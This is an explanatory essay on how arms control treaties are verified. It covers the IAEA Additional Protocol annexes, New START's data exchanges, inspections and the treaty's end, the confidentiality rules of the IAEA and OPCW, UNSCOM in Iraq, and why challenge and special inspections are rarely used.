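The case for reviewing the lists rests on how the IAEA uses the reports. Its analysts compare what exporters say they sent with what importers confirm, and look for trade that appears in public data but not in any declaration. An exporter's report can also reveal something about a buyer that has no protocol. Some countries with substantial nuclear programmes still have no protocol, and others are starting programmes without one. The Board approved a safeguards text for Saudi Arabia that left the protocol out, according to The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear watchdog chief*. If the supplying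 country does not have to report a new type of equipment, the IAEA may not learn that such a buyer has it.

Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues, summarising a 2023 panel that included an IAEA participant, describe bringing Annex II into line with the current trigger list as relatively easy. The change probably is technically easy, because the exporting countries already control the items. But it would also mean asking developing countries once more to accept the suppliers' work, which they were careful not to endorse in 1993. Mayhew answers that Annex II now belongs to the IAEA and does not have to match the suppliers' list. This is legally correct, but a government that distrusts the suppliers may still object if every proposed addition comes from them.

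Other worries are more practical. Some governments may fear that a change would require new legislation. Under Article 16(b) they would not have to ratify again, but a country that has copied the lists into its own regulations would presumably have to update them. Some confuse the annexes with export controls, although the protocol requires a state to report a sale but does not restrict it. Reporting also takes time, and the IAEA's staff have not yet shown governments in detail what they are missing. Goodman and Stern note that two symposium papers in 2022 asked the staff to do so.

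The panel said that member states and the staff would each prefer the other to move first. It recommended starting with informal talks between the staff and a few countries that hold the technology, gradually bringing in more governments, and setting up the formal working group only near the end. This might avoid a repeat of Committee 25, but it would also let the exporting countries shape the proposal before anyone else saw it, much as they did with the trigger list. The talks would have to include some importing countries early to avoid the same complaint.

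Goodman and Stern suggest another route, through the voluntary reporting scheme of 1993. It still exists, although few states use it now that many have to report under the protocol. The Board can update the scheme's list without an expert working group and did so twice in the first three years. Willing governments could report on newer equipment before anyone had to. That would also test whether the extra reports are useful, although they would come mainly from the exporters most willing to cooperate.

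## How did the United States and Russia settle what to show each other under New START?

The IAEA and the OPCW apply their rules to well over a hundred states, most of which have little to inspect. New START had only two parties, and each expected both to inspect and to be inspected. Any access American negotiators won for their inspectors in Russia would also give Russian inspectors access to the same kind of place in the United States. The two countries had already inspected each other for 15 years under the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I).

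START I expired on 5 December 2009, and neither country could inspect the other during the 14 months before New START took effect. The new treaty limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads counted on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. Both countries had until February 2018 to meet these limits.

### What the negotiators kept and dropped

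In July 2009 Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev told their delegations to build on START I's verification system but make it simpler and cheaper. The State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a commentary prepared for the Senate, shows that much of the old system survived. Each side would still hold a database on the other's forces, receive notices of changes and send inspectors to check. Each side did much of its checking with satellites and other remote sensors, which arms control treaties call national technical means, and each again promised not to blind or jam the other's satellites.

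The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011), a defence of the treaty by an American advocacy group, describes most of the changes from the American side.

| Subject | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads counted on a missile | A fixed number for every missile of the same type | The number actually on each missile |
| Inspections a year | 28 | 18 |
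| Sites open to American inspectors | 70, in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan | 35, all in Russia |
| Missile factory at Votkinsk, Russia | Continuous American monitoring | 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile leaves |
| Flight data from missile tests | Helped to check how many warheads a type carried | Exchanged for up to five launches a year |

The delegations negotiated in private, so each change is harder to trace to one government than in the chemical talks. The Center reports that both found many of START I's rules too intrusive and costly. Washington had given up on monitoring at Votkinsk before the talks began, and the George W. Bush administration left it out of the proposal for a new treaty that it sent Moscow in November 2008. Linton Brooks, who had negotiated START I, explained that the monitoring dated from a time when Americans feared that Moscow could bring together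 large numbers of spare missiles and launchers. This, he said, had "proven not to be a genuine worry".

The negotiators kept a fixed number for bombers and agreed to count each bomber as one warhead, although it could carry more. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so an actual count would have come to zero.

Before inspections could begin under New START, each country also had to exhibit a weapon that the other had not been able to examine. Russia had to show the RS-24, a new mobile missile it had deployed after START I expired. The United States had to show the B-2 stealth bomber, which it had never had to exhibit or open to inspection under START I.

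Other places stayed closed because neither side wanted inspectors there. When a submarine went to a shipyard for an overhaul, the database still listed it at its home base, so inspectors had no right to enter the shipyard. According to the State Department's commentary, neither country could adequately protect sensitive equipment in a shipyard, and satellites could generally keep track of the submarines.

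### What each side had to report

The treaty's Protocol contains most of the detail, and its Part Two sets out the database in nine sections. The first two contain general rules and the totals that count towards the limits. The next four cover land-based missiles, submarine missiles, bombers and space launch sites. The last three list the missiles' technical characteristics, the features that distinguish one version of a bomber from another, and other facts such as which sites are open to inspection.

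The entries give the number of missiles, launchers and warheads at each base and the coordinates of groups of missile silos. The dimensions of each type of missile matter during inspections because inspectors may look inside a container or building only if it is large enough to hold the weapon they came to check.

| What happens | When the other side must hear of it |
|---|---|
| The treaty takes effect | Full data within 45 days |
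| A six-month reporting period ends | Full update within 30 days |
| A missile or launcher changes location or status | Within 5 days |
| A solid-fuel missile leaves its factory | At least 48 hours before |
| Work begins on converting or destroying a weapon | At least 30 days before, and again within 5 days of starting and of finishing |

Every missile and bomber also carried a unique identifier, a code of letters and numbers that its owner applied and could not reuse. An American inspector who read the code on a missile in a Russian depot could check whether the database listed that missile there. If the code was missing from the database or was listed at another site, Russia would have to explain why.

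Warheads were an exception to the five-day rule. A country could add warheads to a missile in April and not report them until the update for the end of August. It did not have to report warheads in storage, because the treaty limited only those that counted as deployed.

### One inspection at a missile base

Each year, New START allowed each side up to ten Type One inspections at bases for deployed missiles, missile submarines and bombers. It also allowed up to eight Type Two inspections at places such as depots, repair plants, test ranges and sites that the host had removed from the list. Neither type gave inspectors access to places the host had never declared, so the treaty had no equivalent of the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection.

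Suppose the United States wants to inspect Sosnovka, an invented Russian base with 40 missiles in silos. It gives at least 32 hours' notice that up to ten inspectors will land at one of Russia's two points of entry, but does not say where they want to go. The team leader names Sosnovka in writing within four hours of landing.

Within an hour of that deadline, Russia must stop work on the warheads and keep every missile at the base, along with any container or closed vehicle large enough to hold one. Russia also tells the team how many of Sosnovka's missiles are there. If fewer than half are present, the inspectors can choose another base or go home without using one of their ten visits.

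Russia has 24 hours to bring the team to Sosnovka. The hosts then have an hour to brief the team and state in writing how many warheads are on each missile. Suppose they declare four warheads on each of 20 missiles and two on each of the other 20, 120 in all. The team leader chooses a missile to examine only after the briefing, so the hosts have to commit to 40 numbers without knowing which one the inspectors will check.

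The leader picks silo 17, which the hosts say contains a missile with four warheads. The inspectors want to see the missile's front section, where the warheads sit. The hosts may first cover each object there separately to hide its shape, but the covers must not prevent the inspectors from counting the objects. The inspectors can look at the covers beforehand.

The inspectors count six covered objects. The hosts say that two are decoys meant to confuse missile defences, and the inspectors may check this with a neutron detector, since plutonium gives off neutrons. They first measure the natural background at least 50 metres from any missile, where the average must be 450 counts or fewer. Suppose the average is 400 and the treaty's formula gives a threshold of 480. The inspectors then take two readings with the detector between 7 centimetres and 2 metres from each decoy. If the readings average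 410, they record that the object is not nuclear. They would also report an average above 480, but it would not prove that the object was a warhead.

The four remaining objects match the declaration. Nobody has to prove that they contain nuclear explosives, because the treaty counts every re-entry vehicle (the shell that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere), even if it carries a conventional weapon. The negotiators therefore did not have to solve the difficult problem of showing that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design.

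The team may also spend up to 24 hours checking one silo that the base has declared empty and looking through the maintenance area for undeclared missiles. Inspectors cannot take photographs, but the hosts must photograph anything that remains unexplained if the inspectors ask. Both sides sign the report, and the inspectors may add their doubts and the hosts their explanations.

### Telemetry as the test case

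START I counted every missile of a type as carrying the same number of warheads, so the United States needed to know whether Russia was adapting an existing type to carry more. Telemetry from missile tests helped it find out.

Under New START, the two countries counted the warheads on individual missiles. Inspectors could check how many warheads a particular missile carried, which a test flight could not show. Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, said that "we don't need telemetry to monitor compliance with this treaty." In his letter in the U.S. Senate's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), President Obama mentions the exchange of this flight data separately from the verification tools, as something provided "for increased transparency".

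The American negotiators seem to have wanted some telemetry anyway. The Center calls the provision "a nice win for transparency" for their side, which suggests that Moscow would have been content with less. The treaty required the two sides to exchange telemetry on equal numbers of launches, up to five a year, but only by mutual agreement. The Bilateral Consultative Commission had to decide the number each year.

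The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs*, signed in February 2012, provided for each country to share data on one of its launches from 2011. The Commission chose the same number for every year up to 2018, so each side shared data on eight launches in eight years, though the treaty would have allowed 40.

The Commission also limited how much of each flight the data covered. The recording began when the first stage ignited and normally ended with the command to separate the section that carries and releases the warheads. It therefore stopped just before the part of the flight that would probably have revealed most about how many warheads the missile could deliver. The exchange was a sign of cooperation but did little to check compliance with the treaty's limits.

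Even this small exchange took a lot of preparation because each country had to be able to read the other's recordings. Each demonstrated its equipment and offered to sell the other a playback machine. The agreed list included the American machine's keyboard, mouse and two cables.

### What the Commission could change

Amending the treaty would have required ratification, which in the United States means the approval of two thirds of the Senate. Article XV allowed the Commission to change the Protocol and its annexes on its own, provided the change did not affect substantive rights or obligations. Another clause let it agree on additional measures to make the treaty work better. Both governments had to consent to anything it did.

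The Bilateral Consultative Commission reached eight agreements between 2012 and 2017. The first, *Agreement Number 1* (2012), was on demonstrating playback equipment. All eight took effect on signature, and three, made under Article XV, directly changed the Protocol's requirements.

Agreement Number 5, from 2014, concerned the cover the United States places over the front section of its Trident II submarine missiles. The Russians presumably wanted to be sure that the cover was not positioned in a way that could hide something. The Americans agreed to measure the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the missile's third-stage motor twice, in front of the inspectors. The average had to be within 3 centimetres of an agreed figure, either 23 or 24 centimetres depending on the cover. These figures were based on a US demonstration at a submarine base in Georgia in 2005, under START I.

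Agreement Number 7, from 2017, dealt with the radiation detectors that inspectors bring. A host has reason to distrust these detectors because, for example, gamma rays can reveal what a warhead is made of. The Commission decided that any detector able to measure radiation other than neutrons must leave the country. It also let both sides put their own seals on the cases, so neither could tamper with the detector between inspections without leaving a trace.

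The limits took effect on 5 February 2018, but the next regular update would have described each side's forces as of 28 February. In Agreement Number 8, the Commission ended the reporting period early so that both countries declared the forces they had on 5 February.

The Commission found it harder to settle which weapons the treaty covered. A side that thought the other was developing a new kind of strategic weapon could raise the matter there, but the other side did not have to delay deployment while they talked. During the negotiations, the United States had said that it would not consider future long-range non-nuclear weapons new kinds of strategic arms if they fell outside the treaty's definitions. In 2019, American officials complained that Russia was developing strategic weapons that would not count under the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START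 Treaty* (2021). The United States needed Russia's agreement to bring such weapons under the limits.

### From a pause to the end of the treaty

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. The treaty was due to expire in February 2021, and its terms allowed an extension of up to five years without another vote in the Senate. The Trump administration had tried and failed to negotiate a shorter extension in 2020. President Joe Biden's administration said on 21 January 2021 that it wanted the full five years, and the two governments agreed days before the deadline. The extension kept the treaty in force until February 2026, but inspections did not restart.

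In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia told the United States that it was temporarily exempting every site it had opened to inspection. Russia argued that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching the United States on equal terms. The Protocol allowed a country to exempt a facility in exceptional circumstances. The State Department's 2010 commentary gives as examples an air base supporting a military operation and a site damaged by a natural disaster, and records that both sides expected exemptions to be infrequent.

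President Vladimir Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending the treaty. Russia gave formal notice on 28 February and stopped sending data and notifications the same day, according to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* for 2024. Russia said it would still keep to the limits on missiles, bombers and warheads.

The United States replied on 14 March that the suspension was legally invalid. The treaty allowed a party to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk, but it had no clause on suspension. Washington proposed an emergency session of the Commission, which was supposed to settle disputes about the treaty, but Russia refused, and the Commission could not meet without it.

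The United States responded by withholding information, which it described as a lawful countermeasure. It did not provide its March 2023 data update, and from 1 June it stopped sending notifications about the status and location of its missiles and launchers. It also suspended its part in inspections and the exchange of flight data. Both countries continued to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

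A treaty organisation's members can put pressure on a government that refuses inspection, and its staff can record the refusal. Under New START, each country could only respond to the other's refusal by refusing too, which left both with less information. The treaty let each side publish both countries' totals, but not the other's detailed data without consent. In May 2023 the United States published its own totals but had none from Russia to publish.

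New START expired in February 2026, and its terms allowed no further extension. In September 2025 Putin had offered to observe the main limits for another year if the United States did the same. The offer did not restore inspections or data exchanges, and Washington never formally accepted it. When the treaty lapsed, President Donald Trump called for a new and better one. As of October 2026, there was no public sign that a successor had entered into force or that either country was inspecting the other's nuclear forces.

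### Was the verification too weak?

In 2010 the treaty's critics objected to the smaller number of inspections, the loss of monitoring at Votkinsk and the limited flight data. The Senate approved the treaty that December by 71 votes to 26. Some of the Republican senators who found its verification too weak had supported the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which had no verification provisions. The Center calls this ironic, but those senators may still have been right about the inspections.

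Defenders replied that each Type One inspection did the work of two inspections under START I. By that count, ten Type One and eight Type Two inspections a year would equal 28 under the old treaty. Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that there were "almost twice as many inspections per facility" as before. This is true only with the double counting, which gives each of the 35 sites 0.8 inspections a year, against 0.4 under START I. If we count actual visits, each site would get about 0.5, which is still a modest improvement.

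The treaty's defenders had a good answer on Votkinsk. New START limited launchers but not spare missiles, so counting missiles at the factory gate would not have tested any of its three limits. The count might have given early warning that Russia was preparing to break out of the treaty, though. The 48 hours' notice gives that warning only if Russia sends the notice, or if a satellite happens to see a missile leave without one.

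The most serious charge was that inspectors could check at most ten missiles a year, too few to verify a limit of 1,550 warheads. Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists answered that the inspections were meant to test Russia's declarations. Suppose Russia put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles and lied about them. Inspecting one randomly chosen missile would reveal the lie 10% of the time, and inspecting ten would reveal it about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If Russia cheated on 20% of its missiles, ten inspections would reveal it about 89% of the time.

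Oelrich's calculation assumes that all ten Type One inspections go to missiles, although the same quota covers bomber bases. If the United States used two of them on bombers, the chance of catching cheating on 10% of missiles in a year would fall to 57%. If Russia put extra warheads on only 2% of its missiles, ten inspections would have an 18% chance of finding one. Fifty inspections, five years' worth, would have a 64% chance if Russia kept cheating at the same rate.

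Inspectors could also find that a missile's declared number of warheads was wrong without being able to show that Russia had exceeded the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. Gates and the military chiefs claimed only that Russia would be unable to cheat on a militarily significant scale. They based this partly on American forces' ability to survive an attack and add warheads of their own.

Events after 2022 support this more limited claim. The report on 2024 expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far over the limits that year, although the United States had no inspections or Russian data. It could not rule out that Russia had slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. The report said inspections and data would not have removed all uncertainty about the exact number, but called them "uniquely valuable" for judging compliance. Satellites could apparently detect a large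 build-up, and the inspections mattered most when Russia was close to the limit.

The 2010 debate was mostly about whether 18 inspections a year would be enough, but no inspections took place for almost six of the treaty's 15 years. Oelrich had expected confidence to grow as inspections continued, and his reasoning was sound as long as both governments let the inspectors in.

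## Who may see what inspectors learn?

New START's inspectors worked for either the United States or Russia, so whatever they saw went straight to a rival government. An international inspectorate can keep what it learns from other governments, but those governments then have to trust conclusions they cannot check. Negotiators bargained over who could see inspectors' findings separately from what inspectors could access, and they settled it differently in each system.

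| System | What other governments receive | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Overall conclusions, with details for the Board where it needs them | Overall conclusions, without the evidence on each state |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Every member's declarations, and general reports on inspections | General information, and details about a state only if it agrees |
| START I | The other side's declared data | Most of that data, after three months |
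| New START | The other side's declared data | Both sides' totals, and whatever each side published about itself |

### How Article 15 came to say so little

The 1971 model agreement already obliged the IAEA to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and Rosenthal and colleagues know of no case in which the agency failed to do so. The staff relied on that obligation and included no article on the subject in their first two drafts of the Additional Protocol. In March 1996, Mexico asked the Board for an explicit duty. The third draft then included one sentence requiring "a stringent regime".

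Japan told the negotiating committee in July that this was not enough, because the protocol would bring the IAEA far more confidential information and the draft provided no mechanism for protecting it. Japan pointed out that the Chemical Weapons Convention had an annex on confidentiality and asked the staff to devise something comparable. Spain wanted the protocol to state the agency's responsibilities if information leaked, although it acknowledged that there had never been a problem. The staff agreed to add detail but wanted to keep the procedures out of the protocol because they would need constant updating.

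Governments then proposed several ways to enforce secrecy. Germany wanted every member state to treat a leak by an IAEA employee as a breach of its own secrecy laws. South Korea proposed an independent commission of a few states to monitor the rules and check that inspectors followed them. Brazil argued for giving the IAEA less information in the first place, because it was hard to prosecute inspectors who talked after leaving the agency.

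Article 15, as the Board approved it in May 1997, requires a regime with general principles for handling information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for breaches. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically. These elements come from a Japanese proposal, but the article omits the annual reports to the Board that Japan also wanted, as well as the German and Korean ideas. The staff and the Board decide what happens after a leak and who acts on it. Britain tried to shorten the article by removing a phrase about information gained under the protocol. Iran and the United States were among the countries that kept the phrase, because they wanted the same rules to protect everything the agency knew.

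The protocol also limits what the inspected state itself learns. The IAEA must report its activities to the state within 60 days, the results of any questions it raised within 30 days of establishing them, and its overall conclusions once a year. Argentina also asked for the analysis behind the conclusions, but the final text does not require it.

Other governments learn less. The agency's report for 2007 covered 82 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 47 of them. For the other 35, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still checking for anything undeclared. The annual reports do not give the detailed findings for each state. When the agency has a serious dispute with a country, the Director General reports on it to the Board, and his reports on Iran have usually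 reached the press soon afterwards.

### The annex that Japan admired

Under OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so. The Director-General can also classify it as confidential if a leak could damage that state or the treaty's operation. The annex leaves the levels of secrecy to a separate policy, which the member states adopted in May 1997. OPCW (2017) sets out a revised version.

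| Grade | Harm from a leak | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some | General reports on inspections, routine correspondence |
| Protected | Substantial | Inspection reports, inspection plans, agreements with individual plants |
| Highly Protected | Serious | Samples and their analysis, process diagrams, lists of customers |

A state may put its declarations in any of the three grades. The grade determines how people must store and handle a document, but it does not stop the Secretariat from sending other members what the Convention entitles them to see. If the invented Ostrey works declares 12 tonnes of its ink solvent, the other member governments can learn the figure, even if its government has marked the declaration Highly Protected. This is much wider access than the IAEA allows, and a leak could come from any of these governments. Each must protect the information at least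 as well as it protects comparable secrets of its own, and must explain its arrangements if the OPCW asks.

The most sensitive material usually stays at the plant. Inspectors can read Ostrey's process diagrams and customer list there, and the company can lock up these documents between visits. If an inspector happens to learn the recipe for an unrelated product, he must not write it down. Under the policy, even dust on clothing counts as a possible source of information, so the host may ask inspectors to change clothes or clean their instruments before they leave. As a last resort, the host may keep an instrument.

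The Secretariat may publish general information about how it carries out the Convention, but it needs a state's agreement to publish anything about that state. Even unclassified information is not automatically public. Confidential material may go to an outside body, such as the UN Security Council, only if the state concerned consents or the Executive Council or the Conference decides to share it. A state may not refuse consent in order to escape its obligations.

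Investigations of alleged chemical attacks have a more open rule. The Director-General must send the inspectors' preliminary and final reports to every member state.

### A commission without cases

OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it, and the annex forbids them to disclose confidential information even after that. The Director-General must investigate any breach that a member state alleges. He can discipline current staff, withdraw financial benefits from former staff and, in serious cases, lift a person's immunity so that a national court can act. The OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company could not expect compensation from the OPCW if a valuable formula leaked.

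Since the Director-General would be investigating his own organisation, the annex also provides for a commission to settle disputes over breaches. Governments nominate its 20 members, but they serve in a personal capacity. The commission can hear disputes between a member state and the OPCW, disputes that the Conference refers to it, and disputes that two states agree to bring. The OPCW records that the commission wanted the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague to act as its registry, because it thought that using an office of the Secretariat might appear to be a conflict of interest.

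According to OPCW (2016), nobody had asked the commission to settle a dispute in the 19 years since its creation. This is mildly reassuring, but a company may never find out how a competitor learned its process, and a government may prefer to settle the matter quietly. The commission also acts only after a complaint, while South Korea's proposed body at the IAEA would have checked on inspectors without one. The OPCW's experience is therefore little evidence of whether that body would have found anything.

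### What Washington and Moscow could publish

In May 1994, seven months before START I took effect, its parties agreed on what each could make public about the others. The US State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002) reproduces the rules, which cover 153 kinds of notice.

- For 100 of them, a party could publish the information three months after the activity had ended. These included the full database and its six-monthly updates.
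- For another 29, it could do so after three months unless the country that had sent the notice objected. Most of these concerned movements of mobile missiles, military exercises or dispersals of forces.
- The remaining 24 stayed secret. They included notices of missile flight tests and messages about meetings of the treaty's joint commission.

No party could ever publish the coordinates or personal names in a notice, or the original text of another party's notice. Only the country that tested a missile could publish the flight data, under the US State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*.

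Under START I, an independent analyst could have read in the published data that the invented base at Sosnovka had 40 missiles, though not exactly where they were, and compared this with commercial satellite images or earlier reports. Under New START, the analyst would have had only Russia's totals. The United States gave an unclassified version of its own detailed data to people who asked, so outsiders could follow American forces base by base but had to estimate how Russia distributed its missiles.

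This change made the public more dependent on what American officials said about Russian compliance, though it did not reduce what the two governments told each other. When Russia's data stopped in 2023, outside experts had few official details from the previous decade to compare with their own estimates.

### Refusing an inspector

Inspectors can take home knowledge that no document contains, so governments also negotiated over who could come. The nuclear model agreement requires the state's consent for each inspector. The IAEA sends the person's name, nationality and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to answer. The state can also withdraw its consent later. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board. Under the Additional Protocol, by contrast, an inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months.

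Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state accepts a proposed inspector unless it objects within 30 days. The same rule covers the outside experts whom the Director-General may call on to investigate an alleged attack. A state can later remove an inspector from its accepted list, but once it has notice of an inspection, it cannot object to anyone on that team. Otherwise a host could exclude the inspector most likely to recognise what it was hiding.

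START I let each party object to proposed inspectors and to people already on the agreed list. The treaty permanently barred publication of some notices, including objections to people already on the list. This secrecy probably made it easier to reject someone without a public quarrel, but it also kept outsiders from noticing any pattern of refusals.

A state's right to reject inspectors is open to abuse because the state does not have to prove that an inspector is a spy. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said they were about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. He condemned the decision but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally allowed it. A state can therefore weaken an inspection team without barring it from any site, and replacing an expert on centrifuges takes years.

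### The inspectors in Iraq

Iraq had no such right in the 1990s. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, under terms that the Security Council had imposed after the Gulf War. UNSCOM borrowed most of its inspectors from governments, which went on paying them. It also depended on governments for intelligence, because Iraq's declarations were false and the commission had few means of its own to find what they left out. The United States, for example, flew U-2 reconnaissance aircraft for it.

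Help from friendly governments became harder to separate from spying when UNSCOM investigated how Iraq was concealing its weapons. Some of the organisations it suspected also protected Saddam Hussein. From about 1996 it intercepted their radio traffic, using those governments' equipment and analysts. The intercepts could help inspectors find hidden documents, but they could also help a foreign air force locate Saddam.

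Iraq accused the commission of spying and tried to choose its inspectors. In October 1997 it ordered the American inspectors to leave, and two weeks later expelled them. They returned within days after Russia intervened. In January 1998 Iraq blocked a team under Scott Ritter, a former US Marine, whom it called a spy. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, reported in December that Iraq was still not cooperating. The inspectors left, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and Iraq never let UNSCOM back.

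In January 1999 The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. American officials said the interception had supported the inspections. The Post reported in March that American intelligence had also hidden its own listening equipment in the commission's monitoring system without telling UNSCOM. Butler denied letting any government use the commission for its own purposes. Much of the evidence came from unnamed officials, so the extent of the spying remains uncertain.

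Iraq had obstructed inspectors since 1991, well before the interceptions began, so the spying does not explain its behaviour. But the spying let Iraq make a partly true accusation, which made the inspectors harder for other governments to defend. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission and required its staff to be UN employees. The commission's chairman, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that they get nothing in return. This protects the inspected state better, though a government may be less willing to share a source if it never hears what the inspectors found.

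### What secrecy buys

The policy on confidentiality justifies secrecy as part of an exchange. A state has to disclose enough to show that it is complying, and in return it needs credible assurances that the OPCW will protect what it discloses. If the customer list of a chemical company like Ostrey could end up with a competitor, the company's owners would press their government to declare as little as possible.

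The argument that secrecy leads states to declare more rests on limited evidence. Article 15 came with a large increase in what states had to report to the IAEA, but nobody can tell how much they would have accepted without its promise of confidentiality. In the same negotiations, governments also removed the requirement to report production figures, even though the IAEA would have had to keep them confidential.

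Confidentiality can make it harder for outsiders to judge a disputed finding. In March 2019 an OPCW fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon in Douma, Syria, in 2018. That May, an internal engineering assessment that disagreed with part of the findings leaked, and Russia and Syria used it to attack the report. An OPCW inquiry concluded in 2020 that two former inspectors had broken the confidentiality rules. Director-General Fernando Arias said the two could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. He may well have been right, and a later OPCW investigation blamed the Syrian air force. But much of the underlying material was confidential, so outsiders who read the leaked document could not see everything the mission had weighed against it.

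How much secrecy a treaty needs seems to depend on what its inspectors learn. Russia and the United States declared their missiles in detail for 15 years under START I, even though much of the data became public. Each country already had the other's numbers, so publishing them gave away little. A chemical process, however, is valuable to competitors who don't yet have it. Delayed publication therefore suits counts of declared items better than technical designs.

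For designs, a treaty could let a small panel of outside experts examine the evidence under the same secrecy rules as the staff. The panel could tell member governments whether the conclusions followed from the evidence, without publishing any of it. South Korea's proposed commission was meant to look only for leaks, not for mistakes in the findings.

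## Why are the strongest inspection rights so rarely used?

Negotiators created challenge inspections and the IAEA's special inspections for cases where routine visits were not enough. Governments have hardly used either. According to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no member had requested a challenge inspection or an "investigation of alleged use", the treaty's formal procedure after a suspected attack, since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. No request was publicly known by the end of November 2026. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, counted two attempts at a special inspection, in Romania and North Korea, and no later one is publicly known.

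### Romania and North Korea

Romania requested a special inspection of itself. After the fall of Nicolae Ceaușescu, the new authorities discovered that scientists had secretly studied how to separate plutonium from used fuel, and they told the IAEA on 29 April 1992. Inspectors confirmed that experiments in December 1985 had produced about 100 milligrams of plutonium, one eighty-thousandth of a significant quantity, according to a letter from the Director General, Hans Blix, in the UN's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992). The Board thanked Romania for coming forward and reported the matter to the Security Council for information only.

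North Korea also looked cooperative at first. In December 1992 a British minister told Parliament that his government understood North Korea to have offered the IAEA unrestricted access to any site (Hansard (1992)). By then the agency already doubted the country's first declaration. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the declared plutonium did not match the waste, which suggested that North Korea had more plutonium than it had reported. Inspectors wanted to visit two sites that seemed to hold waste, but North Korea refused.

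The agency first proposed an informal visit by officials, which its staff thought would be "less dramatic than a special inspection", according to an IAEA account of the dispute. When North Korea did not agree, the agency indicated on 9 January 1993 that it might use its special inspection rights, and a mission went to Pyongyang later that month. Blix formally invoked the procedure in February. The Board backed him after seeing American satellite photographs of the sites. North Korea refused again and in March gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

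The Security Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend it and accept normal inspections at the seven sites it had declared. North Korea went on obstructing inspectors into 1994, according to a history on a UN website. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

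### Syria's destroyed reactor

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Seven months later the United States published intelligence that the building had been a nearly finished reactor. Syria let IAEA inspectors visit once, in June 2008, after it had cleared the ruins. The inspectors found uranium particles that did not match anything Syria had declared. Syria said the building had been an ordinary military one. It refused to allow a second visit or give inspectors access to three other sites that might have been connected.

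The agency had physical evidence, an uncooperative state and specific places to visit, much as it had in North Korea. American officials suggested in 2010 that it might be time for a special inspection. Yukiya Amano, Director General since December 2009, instead kept asking Syria to cooperate voluntarily. In May 2011 he reported that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in breach and refer the case to the Security Council, which did nothing.

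Amano could reach his conclusion without a special inspection, so a demand for one would mainly have produced a formal refusal. After only 17 of the Board's 35 members voted for the finding, he could not have counted on much support. A special inspection might still have shown whether Syria had fuel for the reactor somewhere else, which his report left open.

### What governments did about chemical attacks

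The OPCW's members have used several procedures that ask less of the accused state than a challenge inspection does.

| Procedure | Who starts it | Where inspectors go | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification request | Any member | Nowhere | What the accused government is willing to say |
| Technical assistance visit | The member that wants help | That member's own territory | Which chemical someone used there |
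| Fact-finding mission in Syria | The Director-General, with Syria's agreement | Places connected with alleged attacks, when it is safe | Whether someone used a toxic chemical as a weapon |
| Attribution team for Syria | The Conference, in 2018 | Nowhere in Syria while Bashar al-Assad ruled | Who used it |
| Challenge inspection | Any member | Any place in the accused state | Whether that place breaks the Convention |

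Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and the OPCW oversaw the destruction of the weapons it declared. Reports of new attacks began within months. The fact-finding mission set up in 2014 could not say who was responsible, but a joint OPCW-UN team could do so until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. The Conference then voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify the attackers itself.

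In April 2020 the attribution team blamed the Assad government for two sarin attacks in 2017. Syria must either have kept some sarin or made more (Al-Bab, *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons*, 2021). Member states demanded that it declare the facilities involved, and suspended its voting rights in April 2021 when it did not. They could also have asked to inspect a suspected site. Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) examined that option after the Douma attack of 2018 and called it "uncharted territory".

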